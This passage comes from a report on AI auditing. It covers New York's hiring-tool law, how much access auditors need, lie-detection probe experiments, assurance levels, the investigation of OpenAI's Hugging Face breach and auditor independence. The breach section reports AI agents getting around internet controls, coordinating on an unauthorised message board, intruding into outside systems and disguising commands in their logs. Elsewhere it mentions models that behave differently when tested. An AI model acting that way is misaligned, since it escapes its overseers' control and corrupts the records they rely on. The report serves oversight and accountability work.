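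Hoodline (2026) reports that DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find breaches and received only two about these tools during the period. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, with their own complaints, and 75% of these calls were misrouted and never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying, especially since rejected applicants rarely know whether software played a part.

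The Comptroller concluded that DCWP had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it, although Wright and colleagues had understood the law as giving it no such power. DCWP had also not followed its own investigation workbook or asked the city's technology office for help in judging possible violations.

This is partly because the city gave the job to an agency without the right staff. Mayuga (2025), who then led DCWP, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. Mayuga described the department's approach as "education-first".

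In its reply to the Comptroller, DCWP cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, consult technical experts, and ask employers for interviews and demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches that doesn't rely on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

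The department has since become more active, though mostly in other areas. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The department's early actions under Levine concerned matters such as subscriptions and the pay of food delivery couriers, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*. In the autumn, Levine set out a strategy for AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). But no fine or lawsuit under Local Law 144 seems to have become public by early December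 2026.

The New York City Council has not fixed the law either. Its *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the rules for bias audits.

### What a better law could fix

Many of the faults come from New York's choices. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to file each audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool. The agency would publish the audits in a standard format and keep the old ones. This would have saved the researchers most of their searching and shown the agency which employers' audits were out of date.

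A register would not solve null compliance, though, as long as employers can decide that their tools fall outside the law. The law's definition of a covered tool would have to depend on something an inspector can check, such as whether the software ranks applicants, rather than on how much weight recruiters say they give the ranking. According to Gerchick and colleagues, a 2024 study of the law by Lara Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition and helped to limit the audits to race and sex, which leaves out disability, age and pregnancy.

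Groves and colleagues also interviewed auditors, who had struggled to get the data they needed and worried that the law's vague wording would let dishonest companies pick favourable data or comply in name only. Data was hard to get partly because vendors usually hold the technical information, while the law places its duties on employers. A city has little power over software companies elsewhere, so a national law might work better.

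Some auditors want the audits to cover more than ratios. Drawing on experience of these audits, Lam and colleagues propose criteria for Local Law 144 that also cover how the company governs the tool and whether it has assessed the tool's risks. Under these criteria, an auditor would ask who is responsible for acting on a bad ratio, which the law does not require anyone to find out. People who sell audits stand to gain from longer ones, but Gerchick and colleagues, most of whom work for universities or a civil liberties group, also want more in the reports. They want each report to name the people who reviewed the results and explain how the company responds to them. They also want published guidelines for verdicts, so that a "pass" means the same thing in every report.

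Other problems would affect almost any compulsory bias audit, because applicants can decline to state their race and some groups will always be small. A law can require auditors to report the resulting uncertainty but can't remove it.

Requiring employers to publish audit results gives them a reason not to audit their tools. A published low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered protection to employers who publish one. They calculate that breaking Local Law 144 could cost at most $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, although the law does not clearly define a single violation. A discrimination case can cost far more, so an employer that suspects its tool is biased may find it cheaper to risk the fine. Legal protection for employers who publish would reduce this incentive, but it could also deprive applicants of evidence.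 Higher fines would reduce it without that drawback, but only if the agency inspects employers that have published nothing.

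## How much access does an auditor need?

The access an auditor needs depends on the question. Outputs are enough to determine whether a hiring tool selects fewer women than men. To learn why, the auditor may need the training data. Learning who approved the tool requires documents and interviews. Companies often resist showing more than they have to, so it helps to know which kinds of access would improve an audit.

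### Kinds of access

| Kind of access | What the auditor gets | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The model's answers to inputs the auditor chooses | Compare selection rates or error rates between groups |
| Probabilities | How likely the model rates each possible answer or next word | Run a membership inference test |
| Internal activations | The numbers a model computes on the way from input to answer | Look for signs that the model is lying |
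| Weights | The stored numbers that make up the model | Retrain a copy to see what it could do without its safeguards |
| Training data | The material the model learned from | Check labels, coverage and provenance |
| Documents | Policies, risk assessments, incident reports, minutes | Compare what the company decided with what its policy required |
| Logs | Automatic records of training runs, use and access | Check whether a security control worked all year |
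| Staff interviews | Employees' own accounts | Discover undocumented practices |

Black-box access covers only outputs, while white-box access includes activations and weights. People often use "grey-box" for anything in between, such as outputs with probabilities.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors also need to test more than one version of a system. Auditors can use the released version to see how the product behaves in ordinary use, and a version without safeguards to see how much harm it could do if those safeguards failed. They need time, computing power and prompt answers to follow-up questions as well. A company can formally grant access but still make a test impossible by limiting the auditor to a few hundred queries a day.

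### Why companies refuse and why auditors ask

Companies worry most about trade secrets, such as how they train their models and how much computing power they use. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take such information to competitors. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

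Access can also threaten privacy and security. Logs and training data may contain users' conversations, and someone could try to steal the weights from an auditor. Even ordinary access carries some risk, since people have used programming interfaces to work out features of a model, extract its training data and train imitations of it (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

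These are real concerns, but a company could use them as an excuse to hide a fault. One of Reuters' sources said that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks.

Auditors mainly want deeper access because outside testers have usually seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too little:

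- A model can cause serious harm inside the company long before its release.
- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.
- A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But its first point is hard to dispute, because the model mainly responsible for OpenAI's Hugging Face breach was a research model that the company never intended to release.

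Other industries have ways to show outsiders secret material. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the company's offices or on laptops that the company monitors. In mergers, a "clean team" sees the confidential files but takes no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Auditors could also run tests in a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that keeps each side's material hidden from the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

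One measure Reuters describes, having company staff watch evaluators to protect trade secrets, conflicts with these proposals because the staff may see the test questions. A company that knows the questions can train its next model to pass, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the company from observing the tests.

### Three experiments on access

Goyal and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, measured how much extra access improves an audit and tested whether more data or computing power could replace that access. They used two measures of success.

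Mean absolute error is the average distance between an estimate and the true value:

mean absolute error = average of |estimate − true value|

Suppose the true gaps between two groups in three models are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and an auditor estimates 0.14, 0.18 and 0.24. The errors are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.06, so the mean absolute error, where lower is better, is 0.04.

AUROC measures how well a test separates two kinds of cases, such as lies and honest replies. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest replies score 0.6 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

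For each task, the researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe (as a measure of computing power) and how much of the audited model the probe could see. The probe started with the model's answer alone, then got the probabilities or raw scores behind it, and then the activations of the model's layers (the stages in which it computes its answer), one layer after another, starting nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination 64 times.

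#### Estimating a fairness gap

The first task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, pushing some towards a large gap and others towards a small one. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these classifiers and tested it on 253 others, using between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.

More access cut the mean absolute error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With 100 queries and a large probe, outputs alone gave quite accurate estimates.

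This makes sense, because the gap is defined by the outputs, and the auditor's main problem is having too few of them. If a model says yes to about half of each group, and an auditor splits n queries evenly between the groups and counts the answers, the standard error of the gap is

standard error = 1 / √n

That is 0.10 for 100 queries and 0.01 for 10,000. An auditor with black-box access and a high query limit can therefore measure a gap precisely. The experiment did not cover how to explain the gap.

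#### Detecting substituted answers

In the second task, the company cheats by answering the auditor's query about one person with the model's answer for someone else. For example, a vendor whose tool rejects qualified women could hide this by returning the result for a similar man. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they chose a similar substitute that received the opposite decision with about the same confidence.

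Outputs alone gave an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of the probe's size or number of queries, because a bare "yes" reveals nothing about the application it answers. On average, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helped because early layers retain input details that later ones discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

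Even with these gains, the average with full access is only about 0.69, although that includes probes trained on a single query per model. The simulated company also reported the substitute's activations honestly. Inventing activations that match the original question would be harder than changing a yes to a no, but a determined company might try.

#### Detecting lies

The third task used four large language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model received hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and then a user asked it whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

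| What the probe had | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Giving the probes one internal layer therefore helped slightly more than giving them 30 times as much data. It raised their score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less, so a company could withhold most of the layers with little effect on this audit. The benefit varied by model. With only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, where extra data could make up for the missing layers.

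The researchers then tried the same probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training data. In one, a model denies knowing something because the user seems to want it for a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On another kind, where a model under similar pressure picks an answer it would not normally give, the probes for two of the models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More training data tended to make results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, and more access also worsened results for some of these lies. The probes may have learned to recognise signs of an instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lies for other reasons.

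#### How far the results carry

The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with only five inputs, so we can infer little about a commercial system from their exact figures. The reasons behind the results are more general. A fairness gap is a property of outputs, and an output alone doesn't identify its input. The third task used real language models, but only one benchmark dataset. Goyal and colleagues also report many of their results as the best of 64 runs on the test data, which inflates the scores. On the other hand, a better method than their probes might achieve more with the same access.

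The experiments did not test access to weights, training data or documents. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective, while a team limited to the programming interface did not.

They conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing power together, based on the audit's purpose. A company that refuses to open its model for a fairness audit could offer a much higher query limit instead, but this would not help an audit that has to rule out substituted answers.

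### How far each assurance level trusts the company

In the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors who see more have to take less on trust.

| Level | Typical access and duration | What the auditors assume | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; outputs and probabilities from several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Already possible |
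| 2: moderate | Months or more; grey-box access, samples of logs, interviews in several departments | The company is not actively deceiving them, and the areas they sample are typical | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Several years; white-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
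| 4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams, inspections of hardware, unannounced visits | The company may be trying hard to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

When they wrote, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible. The dates they give for both levels depend on large investments starting soon.

A level 1 audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious contradictions between a company's policies and its documents. It can't detect intentional concealment. At level 2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests, which can expose a company that reported only its favourable results, but they could still miss a secret training run. Level 3 should catch most concealment, but it could miss a sophisticated fraud, such as one that tampers with the monitoring itself. Level 4 borrows from arms control, and Brundage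 and colleagues think it might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

A high level does not imply a good result. A level 3 audit could establish that a company's safeguards are terrible.

Deeper audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues put level 1 at roughly $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 at $1 million or more, and the top two levels at several million dollars a year, though they call these estimates very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all developers of leading models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

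### Checking that the evidence is representative

An auditor with plenty of access can still be misled if the company shows unrepresentative material, such as its tidiest files or a more cautious version of the model. This can also happen by accident, for example when engineers update the product during the audit.

#### Independent sampling

The simplest remedy is for the auditor to choose what to examine. Random sampling works only if the list being sampled is complete, so the auditor should check the list against a second source. To test an incident register, for example, the auditor could draw 50 serious cases from the customer complaints system and see whether each appears in the register.

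Auditors can also test the public product. Brundage and colleagues suggest using "statistical model signatures" to check that customers get the model that was audited. The auditor sends the same prompts to both and compares the answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the auditor has to compare many answers to detect a difference. Suppose the audited model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time, but the public product answers "yes" in only 50 of 100 attempts. If they were the same model with the same settings, a result that low would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. The auditor would then have to find out whether the company had changed the model or only the instructions and filters around it.

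#### Logs

Logs are useful only if nobody can change them undetected. In one common design, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint, so it no longer matches the copy in the next entry. If the auditor keeps the latest fingerprint, the company can't rebuild the whole chain without being detected.

Protecting what is in the log doesn't show that the company logged everything. For large training runs, auditors can compare the log with the company's computing capacity. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its logs account for 60 million, the auditor can ask what happened to the other 12 million. The chips may have been idle or under repair, or they may have trained a model the company didn't disclose. Brundage and colleagues warn that this kind of accounting is technically difficult, and that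 auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take the company's figures on trust.

#### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic check called hardware attestation can show more directly whether the deployed model is the one that was audited. The auditor computes a fingerprint of the weights during the audit. Later, a chip in the company's data centre reports the fingerprint of the model it has loaded and signs the report with a secret key built into the hardware. If the two fingerprints match, the weights are the same.

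Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a particular answer came from a model with a particular fingerprint, without disclosing the weights. Such a proof would defeat the substitution trick if it also covered the auditor's input. Producing the proof takes far more computing power than producing the answer, so the method is hard to use on large models.

Attestation works only if the auditor can trust the chip, so at level 4 Brundage and colleagues would have auditors destroy some chips to look for tampering. Every relevant server also has to take part, or the company could run another model elsewhere. The fingerprint has to cover the product's instructions and filters as well as the model's weights, because they also affect its answers.

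### The investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the conditions of the investigation in unusual detail.

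The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question and set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how OpenAI had investigated it and planned to prevent a repeat. It also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

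The outside researchers could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The outside researchers also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, although they could ask for more data and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

#### How the evidence improved

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss relevant transcripts. The outsiders' draft reports pointed out gaps in the selection, and OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, many of them new, for the third visit. These came from agents that had used the unauthorised message board through which they coordinated the attack.

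The researchers then tested whether this set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so they estimated that they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. The check relied on OpenAI's copy of the message board, but it is much better evidence than an assurance that the company has handed over everything.

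The agents had also tampered with some of the records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised a command it ran as a different one. The cases found were small and easy to spot, but the researchers couldn't rule out better forgeries. Auditors of AI agents therefore have to consider whether the system altered the logs, as well as whether the company did.

The transcripts were far too long for the three researchers to read in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes, in one case overlooking a large amount of data. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

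#### What outsiders could not check

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls METR and Redwood's work an independent investigation. It says OpenAI also worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the incident. The METR and Redwood researchers did not see OpenAI's account before publication, and checking it was not part of their task.

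This matters most for OpenAI's response to the early warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test that was using a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The admission is fairly credible because it embarrasses OpenAI, but no outsider has published a check of whether it is complete. The three researchers could study the agents in detail, but their remit did not cover the conduct of the company, which has to answer for the breach.

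METR praised OpenAI for answering questions freely and sharing more data on request. It also acknowledged that its researchers' worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. The researchers stand by their conclusions, but they had reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because it had invited them and they had no legal power to demand more.

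### Embedded evaluators

Since the breach, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit outside evaluators for longer periods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

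OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's agreement. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, much as an audit card would, but the agreement defines what Apollo may see. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

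These arrangements last longer and give more access to the companies than the usual test before release. They are still well short of level 3, where auditors could examine any system or decision they chose.

Deeper access for auditors also doesn't mean that the public sees more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had a high level of access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much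 of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but outsiders can't check whether they would agree with METR's.

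## Who can require an audit, and who chooses and pays the auditor?

METR could examine Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies invited it. An audit can also begin because a customer demands it, because a law, regulator or court requires it, or because an outsider starts one without permission. How it begins usually determines who sets the criteria, who reads the findings and who can act on them.

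### Five ways an audit begins

| Origin | Who sets the criteria | Who sees the report | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own choice | The company, often with the auditor | The company, and others if it agrees | Its managers and board |
| A contract with a customer | The customer, often by naming a standard such as SOC 2 | The customer, usually in confidence | The customer, who can refuse to buy |
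| A statute | The legislature, or a body it appoints | Usually a regulator, sometimes the public | The regulator, and in some cases the courts |
| An order from a regulator or court | The order | The regulator or court | The regulator or court, which can punish a breach |
| Uninvited work | The auditor | Anyone, once the auditor publishes | Nobody directly, though the press, customers and regulators may respond |

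A large customer can get an audit report quickly, because a vendor that wants the sale will produce one. But the customer looks after its own interests. An employer buying a hiring tool may care about lawsuits and stolen data, and the job applicants have no say in the contract.

A regulator can order an audit but leave the choice of auditor to the company. For example, a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), final in 2012, required Facebook to get an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, whose report on the two years to February 2017 found the privacy controls effective. During that period, Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A new order in 2019, which came with a $5 billion penalty, closed some of the gaps. It required the assessor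 to do its own sampling and testing instead of relying mainly on what managers said, and it let the FTC approve or remove the assessor.

### The laws compared

| Law | Who does the checking | Who gets the result | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most listed high-risk uses | The provider | Authorities, on request | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Often an outside body | The provider and the authorities | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
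| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | An independent auditor that the platform hires | Regulators in full, the public with some parts removed | In force |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An independent third party, every year | The act has rules on publication | Enacted in 2026 |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors on a state register | No general duty to have an audit | Enacted in 2026 |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Nobody yet | Legislators will get recommendations on licensing | Enacted in 2026 |

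#### The EU's conformity assessments

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a "conformity assessment" before it goes on sale. The assessment covers the Act's requirements on data, records, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education and credit, the provider does the assessment itself.

Under Annex VI, the provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act and examines its technical documentation. It also confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. Then it signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. The checkers don't have to be separate from the people who built the system, so the procedure isn't necessarily an audit.

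The EU sets requirements for hiring tools but lets the vendor decide whether it has met them. New York City's hiring law requires an independent auditor but sets no standard that a tool must meet.

Some providers need an outside check by a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved. For biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, a provider can avoid this check only if it follows official European standards or specifications in full. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the checks that already apply to those products, which often involve a notified body.

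The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body. The Act limits the resulting conflict of interest. A notified body cannot help design or sell the systems it assesses, or offer consultancy that would compromise its independence. Under Annex VII, it can see the training data where its task requires this, and it must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. National authorities can fine notified bodies, as well as providers, for breaking their duties.

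The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since July, moved them to the dates in the table. Nobody has to carry out these assessments before those dates.

Large general-purpose models come under separate rules. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

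#### Yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act has more detailed rules on auditors' independence than any other law compared here. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, many of which use AI to rank what people see. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates, and any commitments it made under codes of conduct.

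The company chooses the auditor, subject to these conditions:

- The auditor has not sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and will not do so for 12 months afterwards.
- The auditor has not done these audits for the same company for more than ten years in a row.
- The fee does not depend on the result.

The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is "positive", the auditor also recommends changes and a timetable for making them. The platform then has a month to adopt a plan, and must give reasons for any recommendation it rejects. Article 42 requires it to send the audit report and the plan to regulators, and to publish both within three months of receiving the report, though it can remove confidential material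 from the public version. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

This comes close to accountability as Bovens defined it, because the platform has to explain itself to a body that can impose consequences. The weak point is that the platform still chooses its audit firm and can choose a different one the next year.

#### Three American states

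Illinois, California and Virginia passed laws in 2026 on third-party audits of AI, but only Illinois requires the developers of the most capable models to have one. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Illinois act, SB 315, requires an annual audit and sets rules for accessing, keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a plan for preventing catastrophic harm, update it every year, and issue a report before deploying a new model. The auditor therefore has something specific to check, although the developer writes much of it.

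California has started by regulating auditors. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for "independent verification organizations", the American term for private bodies that would certify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. The ban could keep out incompetent firms, but it could also hinder academics and journalists if officials counted their uninvited work as audits.

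Virginia's HB 797 only requires a legislative commission to study how the state should license auditors and recommend an approach. A bill could follow in early 2027.

The states have few settled criteria to draw on. Transparency Coalition describes the 2023 risk framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is voluntary, as the only generally recognised one. The coalition campaigns for AI legislation and worked on the Illinois and California measures, so its predictions of what they will achieve come from a supporter.

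### The White House accord

The US federal government has chosen to rely on a promise instead of a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

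1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

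The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. But the signatories accepted that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Under the fourth layer, the external auditor reports its findings to the company's board. None of the four layers requires the company to publish them or give them to the government. A board committee can hold executives to account because it can dismiss them, but its members owe their duties to the company. The public would have to trust the committee members much as it now has to trust the managers.

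The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the dates that the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI:

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside | End of December 2026 |
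| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have its independent board committee meet and review compliance | End of January 2027 |

The commitments are still voluntary and set no date by which an auditor has to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The order of the dates is also odd, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to check, which the companies will write themselves. The deadline may change very little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had outside evaluators, but it could matter more at the other four companies.

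Even under a voluntary commitment, a signatory that advertised an audit it never commissioned could be taking a legal risk under American consumer protection law. That risk comes from the company's public statements, so the company can reduce it by saying less publicly about its audits.

Reactions have tended to follow people's views on regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls this path to self-regulation "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions open. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

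The most specific criticism comes from Desai (2026), the head of Schellman, a firm that audits technology companies. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

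### Why it matters who pays

An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to go easy on it. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from auditing an AI company and expects to keep the work for four more years. If a damning report has a 50% chance of making the company switch auditors, reporting honestly costs the auditor $2 million on average. If a false pass has a 5% chance of being discovered, honesty is more profitable only if discovery would cost the auditor more than $40 million.

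Most auditors also care about the truth and their professional standing, but the incentive can do harm even if they don't lie. They can accept a narrow scope or give the company the benefit of the doubt. Desai gives the example of a firm that reviews controls it helped to design.

The usual argument for trusting auditors is that they depend on their reputation. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came out. The case supports the coalition's point that a scandal can destroy an auditor, but that risk did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's books.

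In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic concedes in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

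A month later, Anthropic listed its conditions for evaluators' independence, including that they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture has a different financial interest, because it earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. It could lose sales if a finding frightened those customers.

A conflict of interest need not involve money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges's newsletter *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that it is not, because the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because better accreditation or more distance between the staff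 would not change Anthropic's control over METR's access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplies the METR team's equipment and workspace and can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

### Remedies for auditors' conflicts of interest

Each of the main proposals changes a different part of the calculation above. Limits on how long an auditor can serve reduce the future income at stake. If the firm could expect only one more year of work, exposure would have to cost it only $10 million instead of $40 million. Cooling-off periods similarly stop a firm from trading a lenient audit for a consulting contract, or an individual auditor from trading one for a job. The Digital Services Act sets a 12-month cooling-off period for non-audit services.

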